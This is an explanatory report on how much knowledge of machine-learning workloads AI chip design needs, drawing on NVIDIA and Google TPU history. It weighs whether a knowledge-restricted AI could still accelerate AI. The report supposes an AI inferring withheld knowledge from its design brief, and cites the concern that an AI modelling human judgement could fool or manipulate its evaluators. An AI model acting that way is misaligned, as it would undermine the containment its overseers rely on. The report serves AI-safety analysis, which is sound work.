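# Whether AI accelerator design needs knowledge of machine learning workloads

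## The question, and five kinds of knowledge about a workload

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that runs neural networks faster or with less energy than a general processor can. Its designers achieve this by fitting the circuits to a workload, meaning the programs the chip will run and their data. Chip companies routinely deal with the question of how much designers must understand about the workload. The question also matters for AI safety, because some researchers have proposed confining a powerful AI system to a few technical subjects and keeping the rest from it. If developers kept machine learning from such a system so that it could not improve AI, it might still be a very good engineer, able to design chips. The question is then whether it could design chips suited to AI in particular, or only better chips in general, which would benefit AI along with everything else.

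### How an accelerator gets its speed

A general processor (CPU) can run any program, but this flexibility adds overhead to every step because the processor must fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the data before it calculates. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) estimates that fetching and interpreting one instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition. An accelerator avoids most of this overhead because its circuits perform one class of calculation directly. It also runs many copies of the same circuit in parallel, each with a small memory close by.

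Dally and colleagues' main example is Darwin, a chip for aligning gene sequences rather than for AI. Darwin repeats one short calculation many times. Each repetition takes about 37 clock cycles and 81 nanojoules on a conventional Intel processor, but one cycle and 3.1 picojoules on Darwin, roughly 26,000 times less energy. To build that circuit, the designers had to know the formulas and that 16-bit whole numbers suffice, but it is less clear that they had to know any genetics. Dally and colleagues add, however, that most applications need changes before they run well on special hardware. Once arithmetic takes almost no time or energy, memory becomes the bottleneck, and someone who knows which changes the application can tolerate has to rework the method to use less memory.

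### What neural networks compute

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is matrix multiplication. Take a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, form a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. For the inputs 5 and 6, the layer computes:

- 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17
- 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

That takes four multiplications and two additions. A second pair of inputs, 7 and 8, passes through the same weights and gives 23 and 53. Real layers have thousands of rows and columns, and in a language model each set of inputs represents one token, which is a word or part of a word. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".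 Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a step called attention to weigh earlier tokens when processing the current one. Even attention consists mainly of two matrix products, with a normalising step between them that takes less computation.

Knowledge of a workload can directly shape a chip, as it did with Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes a grid of multiply-and-add circuits, 256 by 256 in recent versions. Each circuit passes its result directly to its neighbour, so the chip doesn't need to access memory during a matrix multiplication. This design makes the TPU less general, and it cannot run a word processor, for example.

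The designer of an AI chip needs to know about more than matrix multiplication itself, starting with the sizes of the matrices.

### Memory bandwidth and precision

In the small example, the chip could fetch the four weights once and use them for both pairs of inputs. This reuse determines whether the arithmetic circuits stay busy. Austin and colleagues measure reuse by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. A layer with D inputs and F outputs that processes B tokens at a time performs about 2BDF operations. If every number is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes, the weights take up 2DF bytes. When B is small compared with D and F, nearly all the traffic comes from reading the weights, so the intensity is about B.

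The TPU v5e can perform 1.97 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and read or write 8.2 × 10¹¹ bytes of memory per second (its memory bandwidth). It can therefore do about 240 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. With fewer than about 240 tokens at a time, the arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time because data arrives too slowly. With a single token, they would run at less than half a percent of their peak, and doubling the number of multipliers would not speed up the computation.

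The imbalance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown over time. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one access to off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the data. These figures are for an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process, but the paper finds that the gap has not closed since.

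Low-precision arithmetic, which uses numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, eases both problems. An 8-bit number takes half the space of a 16-bit one, so the same bandwidth delivers twice as many, and the multipliers typically run about twice as fast. It also introduces rounding error, and it is hard to guess how much a network can tolerate. According to Patel and Singh, the weights of a large model can be rounded to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. But plain 8-bit rounding of the values that flow between layers does sharp damage in models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, because a few of those values are often about a hundred times larger than the rest. A designer could not predict this from the formula for a matrix product.

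### Training and inference

Developers first train a network by adjusting its weights over a huge body of examples, then use the finished network, which is called inference. Both use the same matrices but load a chip differently. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of the textbook How To Scale Your Model, counts about two operations per weight for each token in inference and six in training. The extra four come from the backward pass, which computes two more products of the same size for every matrix product in the forward pass, one to find how the weights should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer.

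Training and the opening phase of inference, in which a language model reads the prompt, both process many tokens together, so they can keep the multipliers busy. In the next phase, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip rereads the weights and the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens that attention uses. Ma and Patterson identify decoding as the phase for which GPUs and TPUs are inefficient. In January 2026, they still knew of no GPU or TPU designed solely for language-model inference.

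Three months later Google announced separate chips for training and inference. *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat, 2026) presents TPU 8t, with more arithmetic capacity, for training, and TPU 8i, with more memory bandwidth, for inference. NAND Research lists a memory bandwidth of 8,601 gigabytes per second for the inference chip and 6,528 for the training chip. Either chip can run various workloads, so the purpose of the split is efficiency. Google's engineers could not have designed it knowing only that AI multiplies matrices, because they also needed to know how people use the models.

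### Three proposals to limit what an AI knows

The idea of a capable system with deliberate gaps in its knowledge has appeared in several forms, three of which matter here. None of the three is mainly about AI chips.

The earliest proposal, Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), is also the most explicit about hardware. It assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems. Developers would ask such a system for the smallest possible program that can still learn anything (MDL stands for minimum description length). Minimizing the program's size removes most facts about the world, since they take up space and the learner can acquire them later. The developers would then teach copies of this learner a controlled and audited curriculum, which Drexler calls knowledge metering, to produce narrow specialists such as theorem provers and designers of hypersonic aircraft. Chip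 design is plainly a permitted subject, since Drexler also lists "computer architects" among the specialists and digital circuits among the results that a system might store for later use.

AI research is a less clear case in this scheme. Drexler expects the knowledge a minimal learner needs to fall within the formal sciences, which include computer science. The learner must also, by definition, remain able to improve AI systems. Developers could remove that ability from the specialists with a second round of distillation after the teaching, which would leave them unable to learn anything further. Drexler most wants to keep out broad knowledge of the outside world, such as language and politics, because a system needs it to make and carry out its own plans.

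*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) raises concerns about AI systems' knowledge of a different subject, people. If a system that models human judgement proposes a transit network that looks good, the network may be good, or the system may have learned what people approve of. A system without such a model is less able to fool or manipulate the people evaluating it. The paper therefore calls for more work on AI without human models, and suggests theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as suitable tasks. It does not discuss whether systems should be allowed knowledge of AI research or computer hardware.

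In response to this concern, Hubinger (2020) proposed a design called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it thinks about nothing else. The example applications are protein folding and nanotechnology. Hubinger doesn't explicitly allow or exclude AI research or chip design, though chip design would ordinarily count as engineering. The only AI work he rules out is alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because it would require the model to think about humans.

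Hubinger also warns that technology from a STEM AI might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Faster chips would be an obvious example, although Hubinger does not mention them. Another problem is that a model that considers only its permitted subjects might still create models that consider other subjects.

So none of the three proposals specifically withholds knowledge of machine learning. In the rest of this report, a "domain-restricted AI" is one whose developers also deliberately deny it that knowledge. Whether they can do so is a question for experiments on removing knowledge from models.

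### Why chip design is a good test

The restriction is meant to stop a system from speeding up AI. A chip that does twice as much work for the same money has that effect, because it lets an AI company train a larger model or serve more users. Chip design is a hard case for the restriction because the subject looks harmless by the usual standards. A chip designer needs no psychology or politics and works on problems with measurable answers. A system with no information about neural networks could still speed up AI by designing a better chip.

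The size of the effect would depend on what the system can produce. It might produce a chip optimised for AI, with matrix units, number formats and memory chosen to suit neural networks. Or it might produce a general improvement, such as a transistor that uses less energy or a better method for routing wires, which helps weather forecasting and video games as much as AI. For decades general improvements were enough. Dally and colleagues recall that under Moore's Law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, people could wait and their existing programs would run faster. They consider that era largely over and count specialised accelerators among the few ways left to keep improving. If they are right, a system limited to general improvements would miss a large share of the available gains, and the restriction would have some value even if it were not quite complete.

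The two outputs are not always easy to tell apart. One of Ma and Patterson's proposals is to stack flash memory, the kind found in storage drives, as manufacturers now stack the fast memory beside AI chips. This would give each machine about ten times the memory capacity. Flash wears out when a machine writes to it often, so it could hold a model's weights, which stay fixed during inference, but not the KV cache, which changes with every token. Stacked flash is a general invention, but the decision to put it beside an AI chip depends on the simple fact that some of the workload's data never change. An engineer could learn this from a table of reads and writes without knowing what the data were for.

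### The five kinds

The phrase "knowledge of machine learning" is therefore too broad to settle the question. The table divides what a chip designer might know about a workload into five kinds. This division was made for this reference to help compare cases, and the field has no standard one.

| Kind of knowledge | What it consists of | Example from chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Operation specification | A statement of what the chip must compute: the operation, the array sizes and the number formats | Google Cloud describes matrix units that multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits |
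| Workload profile | A measured record of how a program uses arithmetic, memory and network, without its purpose | Google sized the on-chip memory of TPU 8i to fit the KV cache of reasoning models, according to Vahdat |
| Error tolerance | How much numerical error an application can bear before its results become unacceptable | Ma and Patterson suggest using an old result in place of a late network message, if answers stay good enough |
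| Workload forecast | A judgement about what programs the chip will run during its years of service | Google anticipated rising demand for inference several years before it announced TPU 8i, Vahdat writes |
| Model redesign | Changing the AI model itself to suit the chip while keeping its quality | Patel and Singh describe models whose attention heads share keys and values, so that the chip reads less |

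A designer can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A program may specify 16-bit numbers and a profile may record how many of them pass through memory, but neither shows whether 8 bits would have been enough. A profile also can't replace a forecast, because it describes programs that already exist. Ma and Patterson give an example of experts getting the forecast wrong. Cerebras and Groq filled very large chips with SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, to avoid using slower external memory. This plan was plausible when the companies started about a decade ago, but language models outgrew the on-chip memory, and both companies later had to add external memory.

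Model redesign is different because it changes the workload instead of describing it. It is part of co-design, in which engineers design the chip, the software and sometimes the AI model together, adjusting each to the others. Vahdat reports that Google developed its latest TPUs in partnership with Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its models.

### Knowledge in the designer, or in the brief

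One person can write down an operation specification, a workload profile and an error tolerance and hand them to another as data. A brief might specify a circuit that multiplies 16-bit arrays of certain sizes, list how often each size occurs and how many bytes each step moves, and set a limit on the error in the result, all without mentioning neural networks. Someone who understood machine learning had to choose those numbers, but the designer who receives them does not need to know why they were chosen.

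Drexler sketched such an arrangement in an appendix on engineering systems. One component talks with the human users, and another, the specification generator, turns their wishes into a formal and essentially physical description of the task. Other components generate and evaluate designs from that description, without dealing with the users directly. Dally and colleagues foresee something similar in ordinary engineering, where a programmer would specify an algorithm and its mapping onto hardware, and tools would largely automate the detailed design.

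Forecasts and model redesign are harder to hand to a designer in a brief. A brief can specify twice the memory that today's programs need, but then whoever wrote it has made the forecast and the designer has only followed it. Redesigning a model means proposing a change, often retraining, and checking whether quality held up. A designer who cannot do this must keep putting proposals to someone who can, and will gradually learn about the model from the answers.

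The claim that accelerator design needs knowledge of machine learning can mean that the designer must have that knowledge, or only that someone must have it and pass on the results. The difference determines how much protection a domain-restricted AI's ignorance of machine learning provides. If a good brief is enough, it provides very little, because the people who most want better AI chips are also best able to write the brief.

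The design brief may also reveal what developers withheld from the system. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract tasks leak some information about the people who set them, and Drexler warns that developers must consider what a system can infer as well as what they teach it. A list of array sizes and memory traffic detailed enough to produce an excellent AI chip might also let a capable system infer a fair amount of the withheld knowledge.

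## Graphics processors: chips designed without deep learning in mind

NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) became the standard hardware for neural networks even though engineers designed the early ones for other uses. The company later learned what neural networks compute and changed its chips to suit them. Its chief scientist has published estimates of how much each change helped, which give a rough measure of the value of knowing the workload.

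### From video games to AlexNet

A GPU draws a three-dimensional scene by calculating where each corner of each object falls on the screen, and then what colour each pixel should have. Placing one corner requires multiplying a 4-by-4 matrix by a vector. The corners don't depend on one another, so a chip can process many at once.

Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, count NVIDIA's GeForce 256 of 1999 as the first GPU. Its circuits were fixed, but by 2002 game developers could program its successors. Scientists then noticed that the chips were fast at arithmetic. A GeForce 6 could do 108 billion operations per second, compared with 8 billion for an ordinary processor. To use that speed, scientists had to express a calculation as a graphics task, with triangles as input and pixels as output. NVIDIA removed the need for this in 2006 with CUDA,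 a language for programming GPUs directly. In 2010, after feedback from scientific users, NVIDIA improved 64-bit arithmetic and added error correction for memory. So NVIDIA was already fitting its chips to a workload, but that workload was scientific computing, such as weather models and molecular simulations.

Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two gaming cards of that 2010 generation, called Fermi, to train AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded most computer vision researchers to adopt deep learning. He ran the cards in a bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, in the 2012 contest, none of its five best guesses was right for 15.3% of the test images,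 against 26.2% for the runner-up. They give the training time as five to six days, though Dally, Keckler and Kirk put it at two weeks.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues, who knew neural networks well, had to redesign their network to fit the graphics cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half the neurons on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only in certain layers. NVIDIA's chip designers had provided fast parallel arithmetic and a usable way to program it.

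The next generation, Kepler, came out in 2012. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in a lecture published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that it "wasn't designed to do deep learning". It had 32-bit arithmetic for graphics and 64-bit arithmetic for science, so neural networks had to run in 32 bits, which is more than they need. Some people at NVIDIA were already working on neural networks. Dally had started a research project in late 2010 that became cuDNN, the company's neural network software library. NVIDIA was developing this software some years before it designed circuits for neural networks.

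### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, treats this history as her main example of a research idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. The main algorithms for training deep networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors suited them badly because they execute instructions one at a time and fetch data through a single channel to memory. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats in a 2012 paper, and a paper a year later reported the same task done with two cores and four GPUs. Dally, Keckler and Kirk say the repeat used 48 GPUs, which is still a tiny fraction of the original hardware.

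Engineers also built computers specially for AI in the 1980s. Most were designed mainly for LISP and Prolog, languages for handling logical rules, because mainstream AI research then relied on such rules. Although their designers knew the AI of their day, these machines were poorly suited to neural networks, unlike the graphics processors later designed for video games. Knowing about AI methods helps a chip designer only if those methods are still in use when the chip arrives, so the designer has to forecast which ones will last.

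The hardware lottery means that ignorance of machine learning would not have stopped a domain-restricted AI from designing Kepler, and the chip would still have been useful to AI. Researchers choose and adapt their methods to suit the chips they can buy, so the designer doesn't have to fit the chip to their methods. When someone in the Singapore audience raised the hardware lottery, Dally replied that NVIDIA thinks it is a very good thing.

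But not every machine learning design suits the available chips. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition, contain steps that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Hooker expects specialised chips to make it more expensive to pursue designs that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which might prove better than transformers in the long run but lack efficient hardware. Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other chips. The argument explains how chip designers can help AI unintentionally, but it can't be used to estimate how much more they would gain by designing for AI.

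### Spreading the cost of an instruction

NVIDIA's later chips added features useful for deep learning. Pascal (2016) added 16-bit arithmetic and an instruction that multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Volta (2017) added an instruction that multiplies whole 4-by-4 matrices, using circuits NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Turing (2018) extended this to 8-bit integers, and Ampere (2020) could skip half the weights in a matrix if they were zero (structured sparsity). Hopper added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Blackwell added support for 4-bit ones and joined two pieces of silicon into a single GPU.

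The matrix instruction saves energy by spreading the fixed overhead of an instruction over more arithmetic. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules. One 16-bit multiply-add (a multiplication followed by an addition) uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. Volta's matrix instruction performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions with the same 30-picojoule overhead. All these figures are for a 45-nanometre process.

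| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead given by Dally |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2000% |
| Four multiply-adds (dot product) | 6 | 500% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 22% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% |

The last two percentages, 22% and 16%, seem to be the overhead's share of total energy, unlike the first two, because 30 picojoules is 27% of 110 and 19% of 160. The reduction is large whichever way it is calculated. With the overhead included, a single multiply-add uses 15.8 picojoules per operation and Volta's matrix instruction uses 1.1, about 14 times less. The arithmetic uses no less energy per operation than before, so the whole reduction comes from lower overhead per operation.

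An engineer designing a matrix instruction needs a specification of the operation but doesn't need to know what the matrices represent. Dally calls matrix instructions fairly fundamental and says almost any application needs them, so a designer interested only in scientific computing might also have come up with them.

This source of improvement is nearly exhausted. In the lecture, Dally puts the overhead on NVIDIA's current GPUs at about 11%, so removing it completely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

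### Dividing up a 5,000-fold gain

Dally's slides show that the peak inference speed of a single GPU rose roughly 5,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for Kepler in 2012 to 20,000 trillion for Blackwell in 2024. He attributes the rise to five factors. The table's right-hand column and the split based on it are this reference's own work, not Dally's.

| Source of the gain | Dally's factor | What the designer had to know about the workload |
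|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process, 28 to 4 nanometres | 3x | Nothing |
| Die size (two pieces of silicon per GPU) | 2x | Nothing |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | Operation specification |
| Number formats, 32 bits down to 4 | 32x | Error tolerance |
| Sparsity | 2x | Error tolerance |

The factors multiply to 4,800x. A gain of 6x (3 × 2) required no knowledge of the workload, 12.5x required only the operation specification, and 64x (32 × 2) depended on error tolerance. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, these make up about 21%, 30% and 49% of the total gain.

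Number formats belong under error tolerance because a chip designer can calculate how much energy a shorter format saves, but not how much accuracy a model loses. A circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the bits in each cuts the energy about fourfold. That is true of any program, but only experiments show how much rounding a neural network tolerates. Sparsity also requires experiments, since someone must set half the weights to zero and then check, usually after more training, that the model still works.

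On this split, a designer who knew nothing about the workload would have achieved a 6-fold gain in twelve years, and one who had a specification of the operations would have achieved a 75-fold gain. If the second designer were also told that 4-bit numbers are acceptable, they could pursue most of the remaining gain.

The factors also depend on each other, which multiplying them obscures. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives energies that add up to 4.6 picojoules for a 32-bit multiply-add and 1.5 for a 16-bit one. If each carries its own 30 picojoules of overhead, moving to 16 bits reduces the total by only 9%, from 34.6 to 31.5 picojoules. If 64 of them share one overhead, the same move saves more than half. 32-bit matrix instructions would have reduced the energy per multiply-add almost sevenfold, compared with about 16-fold for matrix instructions that use 16-bit numbers. Knowing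 that neural networks tolerate 16 bits therefore allowed only a small energy saving until the chip had instructions that shared the overhead among many multiply-adds.

### Testing the split

These are a manufacturer's peak figures, and the factors are rough. In the lecture, Dally counts the first two halvings of number size as 4x each and the third as "almost 4x", which would multiply to nearly 64x, but he gives the total as 32x. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI hardware, estimates that training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak speed.

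Epoch AI's figures also come from manufacturers' specification sheets, but they allow a comparison on a single chip. The H100, a Hopper GPU, runs 8-bit integer operations about 30 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones. Because both run on the same chip, the speedup comes from matrix instructions and number formats together, not from a better manufacturing process. For the Hopper generation, Dally's 2023 slides give 12.5x for instructions and 16x for formats, or 200x together.

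The difference comes from general progress. The H100's ordinary 32-bit speed works out to about 66 trillion operations per second, 17 times Kepler's, while Dally attributes only 2.5x to the manufacturing process. The next table divides the gain from Kepler to the H100, without sparsity, in both ways. The second column is again this reference's own calculation.

| Part of the gain, 2012 to 2022 | Dally's factors | Worked out from Epoch AI's figures |
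|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 2.5x | about 17x |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5x | about 7x |
| Number formats | 16x | about 4x |
| Total | 500x | about 500x |

The 7x speed-up comes from matrix units that use a 19-bit format, which NVIDIA offers as a substitute for 32-bit numbers, so a small part of it should be counted under number formats.

The two columns measure different things. Dally estimated the effect of the manufacturing process from performance per watt, but newer GPUs also draw more power. His 2024 slides give a 5,000-fold gain in speed and a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies about four times the power per GPU. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy for a multiplication to a quarter but the energy for moving the data only to half, and on the H100 each halving doubles the speed.

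The 17x seems to reflect general progress, because Epoch AI finds that 32-bit speed doubled about every 2.3 years both on the GPUs that AI researchers used and on GPUs at large. That rate gives a factor of about 20 in ten years. The 17x may even understate what general progress offered, since the H100's matrix units take up silicon that could have held more 32-bit circuits.

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, helps explain how both estimates of general progress can be reasonable. In its model, moving a chip from a 12-nanometre to a 3-nanometre process multiplies peak arithmetic speed by 14.5, but a language model runs at most 2.9 times faster because memory bandwidth doesn't improve along with the transistors. Dally's small factor for the process may be a better measure than the peak figures of what an AI company gains from new transistors.

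The 2x for sparsity is the least secure factor. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, measured gains of 1.3 to 1.7 times on the main layers of language models, on GPUs already using their lowest-precision format. At higher precisions, switching to smaller numbers was faster and more accurate than adding sparsity. Two widely used open-source packages, vLLM and LLM Compressor, dropped support for the feature in 2026 because few people used it. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports speed-ups close to 2x for large matrices on a Blackwell GPU, but for small ones sparsity sometimes slowed the computation down. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports a median speed-up of only 1.06 times on the MI300A. Without the sparsity factor, the part of Dally's total that depends on error tolerance falls from 64x to 32x.

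### Where transistors did most of the work

In *The Accelerator Wall*, an earlier study of other chips, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) found that transistors accounted for most of the progress. They used the datasheets of about 2,600 processors and GPUs to model how much faster a chip should become from more and better transistors alone, then divided the actual gain by the predicted one. The result, which they call the chip specialization return, is the contribution of better design and software.

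Performance per square millimetre rose 510-fold in chips that mine Bitcoin, but transistors accounted for 307-fold of that, leaving a factor of 1.7 for design. Across 24 video games, frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold from older GPUs to newer ones, and design contributed only a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Design and software contributed more for image-recognition neural networks on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture, with gains of up to 6x within a few years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young, with people still finding better algorithms, and expected the returns to level off there too.

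Error tolerance is another explanation, though Fuchs and Wentzlaff do not discuss it. A Bitcoin miner computes a fixed function, and a single wrong bit makes the answer wrong, so designers cannot save energy by rounding. Miners made one large gain when they moved from general processors to dedicated chips, and after that their progress depended mostly on transistors. That gain corresponds to the one NVIDIA made with matrix instructions, which designers can achieve from a specification of the operation, but only once. Because neural networks tolerate rounding errors, their designers could make further gains by moving to 16, 8 and then 4 bits.

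The study does not test Dally's figures directly, because its GPU results concern games and its neural networks ran on FPGAs. But it suggests that his large factor for number formats reflects something unusual about neural networks and would not apply to every specialised chip.

The size of each part remains uncertain. General improvement is the largest single part of the gain up to the H100 in Epoch AI's figures and the smallest in Dally's. Across the two sets of figures, a designer without workload knowledge would have captured between 2.5x and 17x of a gain of about 500x, producing a chip 30 to 200 times slower at its peak than NVIDIA's H100.

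The design work is divided quite differently from the gain. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, and he says the hard part of building an accelerator is everything around the central calculation, such as the memory system and the on-chip network. An engineer could write the code for the core of a gene-sequencing chip in an afternoon. A domain-restricted AI could therefore do most of the work on an AI chip if someone else supplied the small part that depends on the workload.

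That part may become harder to supply. Dally expects diminishing returns from new manufacturing processes. His 2024 slides forecast a further 10-fold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and more specialised models. Much of the first gain depends on how much error models can tolerate at precisions not yet widely used, so a customer has no established figure to put in a brief. The second requires redesigning the models.

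## Google's TPU, and how far to specialise

Google designed the TPU for neural networks from the start, whereas NVIDIA had added matrix circuits to a chip it first designed for games and science. Google's engineers began work in late 2013, and the first version was running in the company's data centres in 2015. They understood their workload much better than NVIDIA's engineers had a few years earlier, yet the main circuit in their chip used a design from the 1970s. Their knowledge of machine learning mattered more for other decisions, including what to leave out of the chip.

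### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

The circuit is the grid of multiply-and-add units described earlier, called a systolic array. *Cloud TPU* (Chao and Saeta, 2019), a tutorial by two Google engineers, works through a three-by-three grid, but a two-by-two grid is enough to follow the method. The example here reuses the tiny layer with weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and its two pairs of inputs, 5 and 6, then 7 and 8.

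Each unit holds one weight throughout. Inputs enter at the top of the grid and move down one row per step. Running totals move one column to the right per step and leave at the right-hand edge. The inputs for the right-hand column start one step late, so that each one arrives at the same time as the total it contributes to.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
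|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 5 + 2 × 6 = **17** | 3 × 5 = 15 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7 + 2 × 8 = **23** | 3 × 7 = 21 | 15 + 4 × 6 = **39** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 21 + 4 × 8 = **53** |

In step 2, the top right unit gets the total 5 from its left-hand neighbour and the input 6 from above. It multiplies 6 by its weight, adds the 5 and sends out 17, the first output for the first pair. Meanwhile, the input 5 has moved down to the bottom left unit, which multiplies it by 3. By step 4 the grid has produced all four outputs.

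It has done eight multiplications and read eight numbers from memory, the four weights and the four inputs. A processor that fetched both factors for every multiplication would have read sixteen, and might also have had to store the partial totals and fetch them back. The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a 256-by-256 array, each input is used in 256 multiplications on its way down, and a full array performs 65,536 multiplications every clock cycle.

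Jouppi, one of the TPU's original designers, justifies the choice by energy in his talk *ML* (2024). In a conventional processor, most of the energy for a matrix multiplication goes into control circuits and into reading registers and on-chip memory, while an 8-bit addition takes only 0.03 picojoules in a 45-nanometre process. The array needs very little control and uses each number it fetches more than 100 times. Jouppi says this cuts the overhead per calculation more than tenfold. The advantage has probably grown since, because by his figures arithmetic takes about a third of the energy it did in 2014, while reading on-chip memory takes about the same.

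An engineer who knew only that a program multiplies large matrices, and nothing about neural networks, could have chosen the same systolic array. Jouppi notes that systolic arrays go back to the 1970s and that mainstream computer architects had largely forgotten them.

Google's engineers also borrowed much of the design of the second TPU, which could train networks as well as run them. They had a tight schedule and a rule against inventing more than necessary. They started from a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and added matrix units. The designers of the Cray-1 supercomputer had done much the same in the 1970s when they added vector units to an older machine. Google's engineers modelled the links between chips on those of a later Cray, the T3E, and reused compiler techniques from scientific computing.

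### The convolution unit Google did not build

Chao and Saeta list what Google's machine learning researchers contributed to each part of the second and third TPUs, and most of it would fit in a written brief. The researchers told the chip designers which types of operation to speed up. This amounts to an operation specification. They also supplied the rates at which models take in data and the latency and bandwidth they need, which belong in a workload profile. They knew that networks train well in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and how large the newest models were becoming.

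A decision to leave something out is harder to put in a brief. In the team's first discussions of the TPU, Jouppi proposed a hardwired unit for convolution, then the main operation in image recognition. A convolution slides a small window of weights across a picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A circuit built for this would have been more efficient than a general matrix unit. The team dropped the idea after a day because researchers kept changing the size of the window, from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 for example, and the way it combined the layers of an image. Image recognition was an early use of the TPU, but after a couple of years it made up only a small part of the chip's work.

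Jouppi's reasoning applies to more than convolution. A chip takes a year or more to design and another to deploy, and then stays in use for six years or more, so its designers must plan for models two to eight years ahead. They can't know what those models will be, only that they will consist of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. He therefore thought it better to give up the last 10–20% of optimisation than to build a chip that would be obsolete after a year.

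A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an ordinary chip is useful for six years. If a hardwired unit makes it 20% faster, it does the same work in five years, so the unit increases the chip's total work only if the chip becomes obsolete less than a year early. For a 10% gain, the limit is about six and a half months. If the 20% faster chip became obsolete after one year, it would have done 1.2 years' worth of ordinary work instead of six.

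Whether a domain-restricted AI could have made the same decision depends partly on its brief. If the brief had described a single image network, the AI would have had good reason to hardwire the convolution. If it had described several, the AI could have seen that the window sizes differed and avoided fixing them, without knowing what the windows were for. But it would have needed some knowledge of the field and of the company to recognise that image recognition would soon be a small part of Google's work.

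### Six years of changing workloads

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) records how much the workloads on Google's TPUs changed. The table gives the share of TPUs used for each kind of network. The first row combines plain stacks of layers with recommendation models, which choose advertisements and videos. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time.

| Type of network | TPU v1, July 2016 (inference) | TPU v3, April 2019 (both) | TPU v4 Lite, February 2020 (inference) | TPU v4, October 2022 (training) |
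|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and recommendation | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | none listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Some columns include training and others cover only inference, so part of the change between them comes from what Google counted. The fairest comparison is between the two inference columns, where transformers rose from nothing to 28% in under four years, while plain and recommendation networks fell from 61% to 25%. The convolutional share supports Jouppi's decision less clearly than his account does. It was only 5% in 2016 but reached 24% in 2019, when the count included training. A convolution unit might have been heavily used that year if it had suited the convolutions then in use.

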